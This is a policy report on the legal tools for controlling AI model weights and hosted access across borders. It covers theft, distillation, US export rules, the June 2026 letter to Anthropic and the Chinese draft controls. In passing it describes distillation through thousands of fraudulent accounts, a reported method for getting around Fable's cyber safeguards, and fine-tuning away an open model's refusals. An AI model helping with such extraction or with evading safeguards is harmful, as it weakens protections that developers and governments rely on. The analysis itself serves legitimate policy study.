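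Winning an award is easier than enforcing it. Hytera did business in the United States, which gave American courts leverage over it. In April 2024 the trial judge fined it $1 million a day and banned it from selling two-way radios anywhere until it dropped a related lawsuit in China. Hytera withdrew the lawsuit, and the appeals court then suspended the penalties. But Hytera (2025) told the Supreme Court that two of its subsidiaries, which Motorola had also sued, went bankrupt before the appeal. A Chinese company with no American customers, property or bank accounts can ignore a US judgment, since no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce it.

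The laboratory could instead sue in the host state. Members of the World Trade Organization, including China, Malaysia and Singapore, must protect trade secrets in their own law. A Malaysian court could order the hosting firm to preserve the file and hand it over, and court officers could enforce the order. The laboratory would have to prove that the file was its model. This is simple for an exact copy, which has the same digital fingerprint as the original, a short string calculated from the file's contents. A little fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so experts would then have to compare the weights directly.

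A Chinese court has the same power over the Shanghai company, but it might not use that power against a firm whose work the government valued.

### Ordering a company to act worldwide

The Singapore copy is the easiest to deal with because an American company controls the machine. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with a warrant can make such a company hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The laboratory can also ask a court to order deletion, though the cloud company would probably delete the file as soon as it had good evidence that the file was stolen.

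Worldwide orders cause more trouble when a court tells a foreign company what people everywhere may see. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld such an order by seven votes to two in *Google v. Equustek* in 2017. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a distributor, Datalink, of using its trade secrets to make a competing product. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its products to new pages. A judge then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

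In late 2017, a federal court in California granted Google's request to declare the order unenforceable in the United States, relying on an American law that shields internet companies from liability for other people's content. Google then asked the Canadian court to lift the order. The judge refused in 2018 because Google could obey it without breaking American law, which did not require Google to show the websites. The worldwide order remained in force in Canada, where Google has a large business, although no American court would enforce it. Datalink's websites stayed online throughout because the order covered only search results.

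An Australian judge took a narrower view in 2024. After a bishop was stabbed during a church service in Sydney, the country's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates harmful online material, told X Corp to remove 65 posts that showed the attack. X blocked them in Australia but left them up elsewhere, so Australians could still see them by using a VPN. On April 22 the Federal Court temporarily ordered X to hide the posts from users everywhere, but X kept them visible abroad. In May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend the order. He doubted that the law, which requires companies to take "all reasonable steps", let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see, and he expected foreign courts to disregard such an order. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

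A worldwide order to delete stolen weights would have a better chance than either of these. The Australian posts were lawful in most of the world, including the United States, where X is based, whereas few countries would defend a right to keep a stolen trade secret. Deleting the file from its host would also accomplish more than removing a link from search results. But in both cases the court was dealing with a large company that had business in the country. The Malaysian hosting firm may have none in the United States, and an American order would then have little practical force against it.

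### Is distillation theft?

Distillation raises a more basic dispute, because the foreign developer copies a model's answers and never has its weights. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, together had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours strong action, cites an estimate that these exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. At about 4.5 gigabytes per billion tokens, that is 0.7 to 1.8 terabytes of text, roughly the size of a very large model's weights. The requests came through networks of fraudulent accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

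In June 2026 Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. The same month, OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. As early as January 2025, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of copying its models.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper that its R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some AI-written text. China's commerce ministry said in October 2026 that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, but the ministry was responding to American sanctions on companies linked to Ding.

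The accusers hold the usage records, and they compete with the companies they accuse. The records could show that someone collected answers on a large scale without showing who received them or how much they helped. CNAS concedes that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do this. It also points out that Chinese models' strength in science and programming could come from either distillation or a decision to focus on those subjects. Cloud companies that resell American models promise their customers privacy, so the developers may not see those customers' exchanges with the models.

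Even with good evidence, a developer would have to show that the distiller took something the law protects. Copyright is a weak basis because American courts require a human author, and developers' terms of service usually give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. Trade-secret law is more promising, but the developer has shown every answer to a customer. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also expressly allows reverse engineering, working out how a product was made by studying it.

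Lawyers who consider distillation theft point to the fraudulent accounts, because the same Act lists misrepresentation as an improper way of obtaining a secret. They can also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that collecting so many could amount to stealing the secret database behind them. Opponents can reply that the quotes were pieces of the database, while a model's answers contain none of its weights, and training on the answers produces different weights.

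American hacking law depends on whether the user had permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to information on a computer does not violate that law by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. A distiller with a valid account could rely on that ruling. It would help much less if the distiller had returned under a false name after the developer banned it. In 2016 an appeals court held a company liable for continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop.

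The developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on a model's answers, so breach of contract is the simplest claim, but breaking a contract is not theft. It may be the only claim against a customer the developer knowingly accepted. The Atlantic Council cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and American export rules did not forbid this.

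In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill describes unauthorised extraction of a model's abilities by "entities of concern" as a threat to national security. It would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible.

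## Can export controls reach an AI model, or only the file?

Export controls attach to an item, and anyone who holds it has duties that depend on what it is and where it is going. Prosecutors and courts, by contrast, deal with people and companies that have broken the law. The main American export controls are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them.

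Export controls fit a file of model weights fairly well, since one person can hand it to another, but they are poorly suited to a hosted model that answers questions over the internet. The US government wrote a rule for weight files in January 2025 and never enforced it. In June 2026 it tried to control two hosted models by sending their developer a letter.

### How export law follows an item

The EAR apply to everything in the United States, to American-made items wherever they are, and to some foreign goods with American content or made with American technology. Most of these items need no licence. An exporter checks a control list, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and shows which destinations require a licence. Items without their own entry can go almost anywhere, though separate rules forbid supplying them to certain users, such as the military intelligence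 services of China and Russia.

Suppose the list had an entry for the weights that the engineer in the earlier example stole. Copying them from California to Malaysia was an export. If the Malaysian hosting firm sends a copy to Thailand, that is a re-export, meaning a shipment from one foreign country to another. It needs an American licence even though no American takes part. Passing the copy to another company in Malaysia is an in-country transfer, which can also need a licence. The EAR also forbid anyone to buy, store or use an item that they know was exported illegally. A hosting firm that found out what the file was and kept it would break American law, even though the firm is in Malaysia.

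An export can also take place entirely inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Foreign persons are, roughly, people who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents, and companies incorporated outside the United States. If weights are on the list, a laboratory in San Francisco might need a licence before a Chinese engineer on a work visa could handle them, but not after the engineer got a green card.

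The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. In 2020 BIS broadened it to cover chips that foreign factories made to designs by Huawei, a Chinese electronics company. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, stopped taking Huawei's orders. In 2023 Seagate, which is run from California, agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7 million hard drives covered by a similar rule. BIS could fine Seagate because the company does business in the United States. BIS's main tool against companies that don't is the Entity List, which cuts listed companies off from American goods.

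### The January 2025 rule on weights

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights on the export control list for the first time. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a new entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS chose to control weights partly because thieves can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

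At 40 percent of its peak speed, an Nvidia H100 accelerator performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 100,000 of them would need 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. In early 2025, only a few companies could train a model on that scale.

The rule required a licence to send such weights to anyone in any country, with several exemptions. Open-weight models needed no licence, and neither did closed models less capable than the best open one. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, also exempts companies in 18 allied countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan, unless the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters outside the group. American and allied companies could also store weights in most other countries if the building met security standards, but not in China or other countries under an American arms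 embargo.

BIS imposed no new limits on using a model over the internet. It wanted foreign customers to keep access to American models while the weights stayed in secure buildings. The table shows how the rule would have treated a closed American model above the threshold.

| Recipient | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A German company in Germany | No |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes |
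| An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia | No, if it met the security standards |
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes |
| A Malaysian customer using the model over the internet | No |

The threshold measured the number of operations used in training, which becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do as training methods improve. Mixture-of-experts models also use fewer operations for their size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token of text. Kimi K3 has about 103 billion active weights, so it would reach 10^26 operations only after about 162 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported using 15.5 trillion for the earlier K2. This estimate leaves out later stages of training, but K3 might well have stayed below the threshold even if it had been a closed American model.

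### Weights trained abroad on American technology

The 2025 rule also covered some weights that had never been in the United States. It applied the foreign direct product rule to AI by treating a data centre as a factory and the trained weights as its product. If a developer trained a closed model above the threshold in a data centre whose accelerators were subject to the EAR, the model's weights were also subject to the EAR.

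TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan with American technology, so they are subject to the EAR. If a French company had used them to train a large closed model in Sweden, the model's weights would have been subject to the EAR too. The company would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in India, even though neither the company nor the customer was American. Fine-tuning or compressing the weights would not have removed the licence requirement, because the rule expressly covered modified versions.

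This would have given the United States a legal claim over almost every large closed model trained abroad, since most developers use Nvidia's accelerators. Switching to Chinese chips might not have avoided that claim. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports a BIS warning that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators also risked violating the EAR. But BIS cannot inspect a data centre in Shenzhen, and Chinese developers often publish their weights, so the rule would not have covered those models.

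BIS had more power over American cloud companies. In the rule, it warned those renting out computing power for training large models that they should ask whether a customer outside the allied group planned to take the weights abroad. A company that ignored the warning risked liability for helping with an illegal export.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. That month BIS, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS removed ECCN 4E091 and the related foreign direct product rule as part of its new rule on remote access to accelerators. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the new rule's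 effective date as November 19, 2026.

Unpublished weights probably remain subject to the EAR as technology with no entry of its own on the control list. BIS can therefore still restrict exports to particular users, or tell a company by letter that it needs a licence, but no general rule requires a licence to send the weights abroad.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Thubron explains in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that both models used the same underlying model. Mythos was available only to selected researchers and organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. Fable was the public version, with safeguards against dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

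On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses such letters to tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence, without issuing a general rule. The letter's main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

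Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. An internet address gives a rough location and a payment card usually gives a name, but neither proves citizenship. A business customer may also have thousands of employees whom Anthropic has never identified. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

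The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026, republished by Mondaq) cites reports that another American company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards. The method supposedly let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a much milder account. Anthropic understood that the method mostly involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models could also find. Hoefer mentions another possible reason, a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said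 the government had never raised the matter.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed certain trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos, and lifted the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees using it. The letter did not cover Fable. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its next models to a small group of partners.

Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls completely on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing a BIS evaluation of the remaining risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Fable returned on July 1. Thubron wrote before the withdrawal that Anthropic had already restored Fable with nationality checks, which conflicts with the other accounts. If he is right,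 sorting users by nationality was difficult at short notice but possible.

### Is an answer an export?

The June 12 letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence by letter if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

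Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported cyber abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no earlier case in which these grounds supported a licence requirement for every foreign person. The government could reply that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agent can open an account from Canada. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress ask whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and public notice that section 4817 requires.

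Even if both provisions apply, the government still has to show that something was exported. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives text, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model's technology is a considerable stretch. BIS said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology was not a release.

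BIS had taken the same view of cloud services in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, advising that using software on a remote server was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill had not become law by November 2026. BIS's support for the bill suggests that it did not already have that power.

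The government's best reply is probably that distillation can slowly transfer the technology to someone who has access to the model. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

Distilling a model and rebuilding source code are an imperfect comparison, because rebuilding source code is slow and inefficient, while Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of distilling its models on a large scale. But because distillation takes millions of exchanges, it could more easily justify limits on how much a customer uses a model, or checks on suspicious accounts, than a ban on a Canadian programmer's first question.

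Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested treating a model's individual answers as exports. If an answer contains information needed to develop a controlled item, sending it abroad could be an export, just as emailing the same text would be. This theory avoids the question of whether the model itself has been released, but it covers only certain answers, and the letter named the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

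The government's case is much stronger for the weights. Harvard Law Review accepts that access to them is probably a release of technology. If the grounds for the letter were valid, Commerce could require a licence before Anthropic copied the weights to a foreign data centre or let a foreign employee handle them. The rest of the ban, which affected far more people, depended on the weaker argument about answers.

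Sanctions are another possible tool, and the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But sanctions law protects the free exchange of "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put powerful models in a temporary category on the control list, with technical criteria that every developer could read.

No court settled the matter. Legion, a California company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued on June 23 because its Canadian programmers had lost access to Fable. The company dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

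### Did the order work?

The letter took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours, which shows how much power the government has over a domestic developer. Whether the shutdown prevented any harm is much less clear, and depends partly on what export controls are supposed to achieve.

Hoefer describes two approaches. One is to control a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. By that test, the order achieved little if Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws, because an attacker could switch models. The other is to control any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Its supporters argue that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

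The second approach is a good argument for acting quickly on incomplete evidence. But it needs to specify which abilities are dangerous enough to justify action, since almost every leading model has some that could do harm. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, already tests leading models before release. Hoefer points out that no published standard links the center's findings to restrictions, so developers cannot know in advance what would lead to a ban.

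Critics were harsher. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety, and notes that the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models only ten days earlier. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the order "boomeranged". It points out that American and British authorities had reviewed Fable before its release, and that Anthropic was already in court with the administration over another matter.

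The order did give the government time and a strong bargaining position. Anthropic held talks with officials about security, and Mythos came back in stages, starting with organisations that defend critical infrastructure. Officials may have obtained useful changes in private, but they have not published evidence of any. The harm is easier to see, since customers at home and abroad lost both models without warning, some for 19 days, and foreign governments learned that this could happen again.

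### What the letter could not do about a copy abroad

The letter worked because Anthropic, its executives and its bank accounts were within reach of American courts. If a Chinese group already had a copy of Mythos's weights, it could have kept using them after June 12. A developer distilling the models would have lost access to new answers but kept those it had already collected.

An is-informed letter also binds only the company that receives it, and a thief or a foreign hosting firm with a copy would not have received one. The control list has had no entry for weights since November 2026, so a Malaysian firm that sent a stolen copy to an ordinary customer in Thailand would probably need no American licence. The ban on handling illegally exported items would apply only if the original export had needed a licence. American export law may therefore cover a stolen copy less fully now than it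 would have under the 2025 rule, although the theft would still violate trade-secret law.

| What is abroad | Does it need an American export licence? | Whom can the US government compel? |
|---|---|---|
| A user of a model hosted in the United States | Disputed | The developer |
| Weights on an American cloud company's server | Only for restricted users or by letter | The cloud company |
| A stolen copy held by a foreign firm | Only for restricted users or destinations | Usually nobody directly |
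| A model distilled and trained abroad | Probably not | Usually nobody directly |

Restoring ECCN 4E091 would help with the weights in the second and third rows. Prosecutors could bring another charge against a thief, and BIS would have a clearer reason to put a foreign hosting firm on the Entity List. A firm that needs American accelerators might delete the file to stay off the list. Restoring the control would not make a hidden copy on a private drive easier to find or seize.

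### Buying access through a subsidiary

A Chinese company may not need to steal an American model if it can buy access through a foreign subsidiary. OpenAI and Google, for example, reportedly supplied services to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

Since 2023, export rules have required a licence for advanced chips going to a Singapore company with a Chinese ultimate parent, just as they do for the parent. BIS introduced this requirement after reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The 2025 rule on weights also applied to companies with a Chinese ultimate parent, so Alibaba's Singapore unit could not have received a covered model's weights without a licence. It could still have paid to query the same model, because BIS did not regulate hosted access.

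The June 2026 letter would have covered the Singapore units because it applied to all foreign companies. But under the EAR, a company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person, even if its parent is Chinese. A Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary could apparently have kept its access, as long as only Americans and permanent residents in the United States used the models. Legion, an American company with no reported Chinese connection, could not legally have given its Canadian programmers access.

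A rule based on the customer's ultimate parent company would have been narrower and closer to the stated concern about foreign military intelligence. Developers can adopt such a rule themselves. In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies more than 50 percent owned by groups based in China and other unsupported countries, wherever those companies were located. This kind of rule works only if the developer can find out who owns the customer, so it does little to stop accounts in false names, like those Anthropic later accused Alibaba of using. One developer's terms also do not bind its competitors.

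BIS applied the ultimate-parent test to rented computing power in November 2026, but apparently had not replaced the weights control by December. BIS sends letters like its June letter to Anthropic confidentially, so others could exist without the public knowing. The June letter became known only because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg later printed the text.

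## Can weights be recalled or kept out once they are published?

The January 2025 rule and the June 2026 letter dealt with closed models. A developer that publishes its weights gives them to everyone at once, including adversaries. The developer's home country can try to stop the release or suppress the copies afterwards, and other countries can try to keep the model out. Stopping the release works best, but in the United States it raises the hardest legal questions.

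### The exemption for published information

The EAR do not apply to published information. Under section 734.7, software or technology counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. Gomes quotes the passage of the January 2025 rule that extended this exemption to weights.

Under the 2025 rule, an American developer would have needed a licence to send a large closed model to one company in India, but the exemption would have let the developer publish the same file worldwide without one. BIS judged at the time that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. Politics probably mattered too. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points to the backlash against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that covered open models and that the governor vetoed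 in 2024.

Because the exemption is only a regulation, BIS could narrow it. The US government has withheld it from some encryption programs and from files for 3D-printing guns, and both decisions led to years of litigation.

### Encryption and free speech

For much of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. The export controls applied to electronic software but not to printed books, so in 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of a new version, about 6,000 pages, and shipped the books to Europe. Volunteers there scanned the pages and rebuilt the program legally.

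Nobody could print the weights of a large model. At two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, Kimi K3's weights would fill about a billion pages.

Others challenged the rules in court under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a rule that requires official permission before publication. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled two to one that his source code was speech. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had too little protection against delay. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never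 took place.

The ruling in *Junger v. Daley* still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The government told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code without a licence, but needed one for the same code in electronic form. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licence requirement was valid, and noted that national security could justify some limits.

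A year later, an appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. The encryption cases established that code can be speech, but left the government considerable room to regulate what code does.

### The exception for gun files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. Users downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down, which it did, but copies remained on file-sharing sites.

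Defense Distributed sued in 2015. An appeals court refused to let it publish its files while the case continued, partly because the harm to national security could be permanent. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to allow publication. Several states sued to stop this, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked it.

In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's export controls to the EAR. The EAR's exemption for published information would have released the gun files from control, so the Commerce Department added an exception to section 734.7. If a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use a file directly to make a gun, or a gun's frame or receiver, the file remains subject to the EAR even after someone posts it online.

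The exception for gun files is the closest precedent for a control on open weights. It depends on whether a machine can use the file, and a computer can run weights as soon as someone loads them. BIS could write a similar exception for models with particular abilities or above a certain size. However, the exception has not made gun files hard to find, and one for weights might have the same problem.

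### Are weights speech?

The argument for protecting weights as speech starts with *Junger*. Researchers publish weights so that others can examine, compare and change them, much as programmers share source code. Requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint, and the government could use licensing to favour developers it liked. On this view, the file is protected because it communicates something to specialists, even if most people only use it to run a chatbot.

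Opponents reply that source code is different because a programmer can read it. Nobody can read trillions of numbers and see what information they encode, and training produced those numbers without a human author choosing them. Specialists learn from weights, but usually by running experiments on them. Most people download the file for what it does, which makes it more like the gun files or the DVD program than like a mathematician's source code.

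The opponents' argument is probably stronger for a narrow rule, such as a licence for models that can carry out a serious cyberattack. A court could treat publishing weights as partly speech and still uphold a limit on a dangerous function. A licence requirement for every large model would be much easier to challenge, because it would also stop the release of many harmless models.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required the censor to decide quickly and to go to court to justify any ban. A confidential letter with no deadline, such as the one Anthropic received in June 2026, would be hard to defend under that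 standard if it forbade an open release.

### China's draft catalogue

China has no comparable constitutional obstacle, and most of the leading open-weight models are developed there. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses July 2026 reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.AI) about limiting transfers of weights abroad.

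On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, China would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence to export the other 17.

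According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the restricted group includes the core technology of a large model, such as its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any of three tests:

- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain abilities at the time of export.

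The first test is the same as in the American rule of January 2025. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that no released Chinese model was thought to meet it by October 20. The largest had used about a fifth of the operations required. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceeded two trillion parameters. A developer could avoid the parameter test by making its next model slightly smaller.

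The third test is the broadest. The draft names no ranking body, and ChinaTalk reports that the rankings could cover overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or worldwide usage. A fairly weak model could qualify if many people used it. The ministry would have a lot of discretion, and a developer might not know before release whether its model was covered.

Training data can also bring a model under the draft. China would prohibit exports of models offered as services if they were trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and would require a licence if they were trained on "important data", the next category. Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that these controls could apply even if the data never left China. The draft exempts a model if important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the developer met several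 other conditions. It also exempts a model if the data was lawfully available to the public.

Under the draft, the rules for a model would depend on how it goes abroad. The table shows how they would apply to a model that met any of the three tests but had none of the prohibited abilities or training data. An API lets other software query a hosted model.

| How the model goes abroad | Chinese export licence under the draft |
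|---|---|
| Foreign customers query it through an API, app or website | Not needed |
| Foreign users download weights that are already public | Not needed |
| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Needed, probably automatic |
| The developer runs it in its own data centre abroad | Needed, probably automatic |
| The developer gives the weights to a foreign cloud company | Needed |

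Like the American rule of 2025, the Chinese draft would control transfers of the weight file but not hosted access. The main difference is that the American rule let developers publish weights without asking permission, whereas the Chinese draft would make them apply first. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's promise that open releases could go ahead as soon as the developer registered. But an analyst cited in Shivam (2026), *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, thought it unclear what that would mean in practice.

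Even if approval were automatic, the ministry would learn of a release before it happened. It could then delay a particular model or ask for changes, and the developer would have little choice but to agree. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the draft as the government showing that it can stop the outflow, though it is not doing so now.

### Registration and the months after the draft

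One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports they had already started. The duty applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the catalogue had come with a temporary registration system.

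Registration does not seem to have stopped open releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays an October 22 post in which a state media account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then completed open releases and licensing abroad. The account had an obvious interest in showing that the system worked smoothly.

The public could comment on the draft until November 15. The ministry does not appear to have issued a final catalogue since then. On November 20, Akin described the scope of the controls as unsettled, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on December 3, still calls the draft a proposal.

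Developers have already become more cautious. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba presented the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models. The draft would prohibit exports of some AI technology for writing malicious code, and the promised automatic licences do not cover prohibited items. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons for withholding the weights, since it can charge for access to a model that nobody else can host.

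Removing hacking material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with a published model. Someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals gets only the abilities it already has. A skilled user could still train it on the missing material, but this takes more data, work and computing power than removing refusals.

### Two attempts to take files back

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent. Within days, a programmer released software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. Meta later sent GitHub, a website for sharing code, a copyright notice against a program that downloaded the weights. GitHub removed the program, but the files kept circulating. In July,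 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, openly and allowed most commercial use.

Anthropic had a similar problem in March 2026, when it accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a routine software update. The leak contained about 500,000 lines of code but no model weights. Developers copied the code to GitHub within hours, and Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published itself. Anthropic called this a mistake and cut its request to one repository and 96 copies of it. The leaked code stayed available on other sites, and versions rewritten in other programming languages stayed on GitHub.

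In both cases an American company quickly got an American website to remove files, but neither Meta nor Anthropic could get every copy removed. Copyright may not protect weights, which would make recalling them even harder for a home state. A court order or a new law could replace the copyright notice, but the copies would still be in many countries.

The size of a model also affects how many people keep copies. Anyone can store half a million lines of code or LLaMA's smallest model on an ordinary laptop. Far fewer people would copy a file of more than a terabyte they couldn't run. Removing a very large model from the main websites soon after release might therefore limit casual use considerably, though a foreign government or company could have downloaded it within the first hour.

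### Kimi K3 after its release

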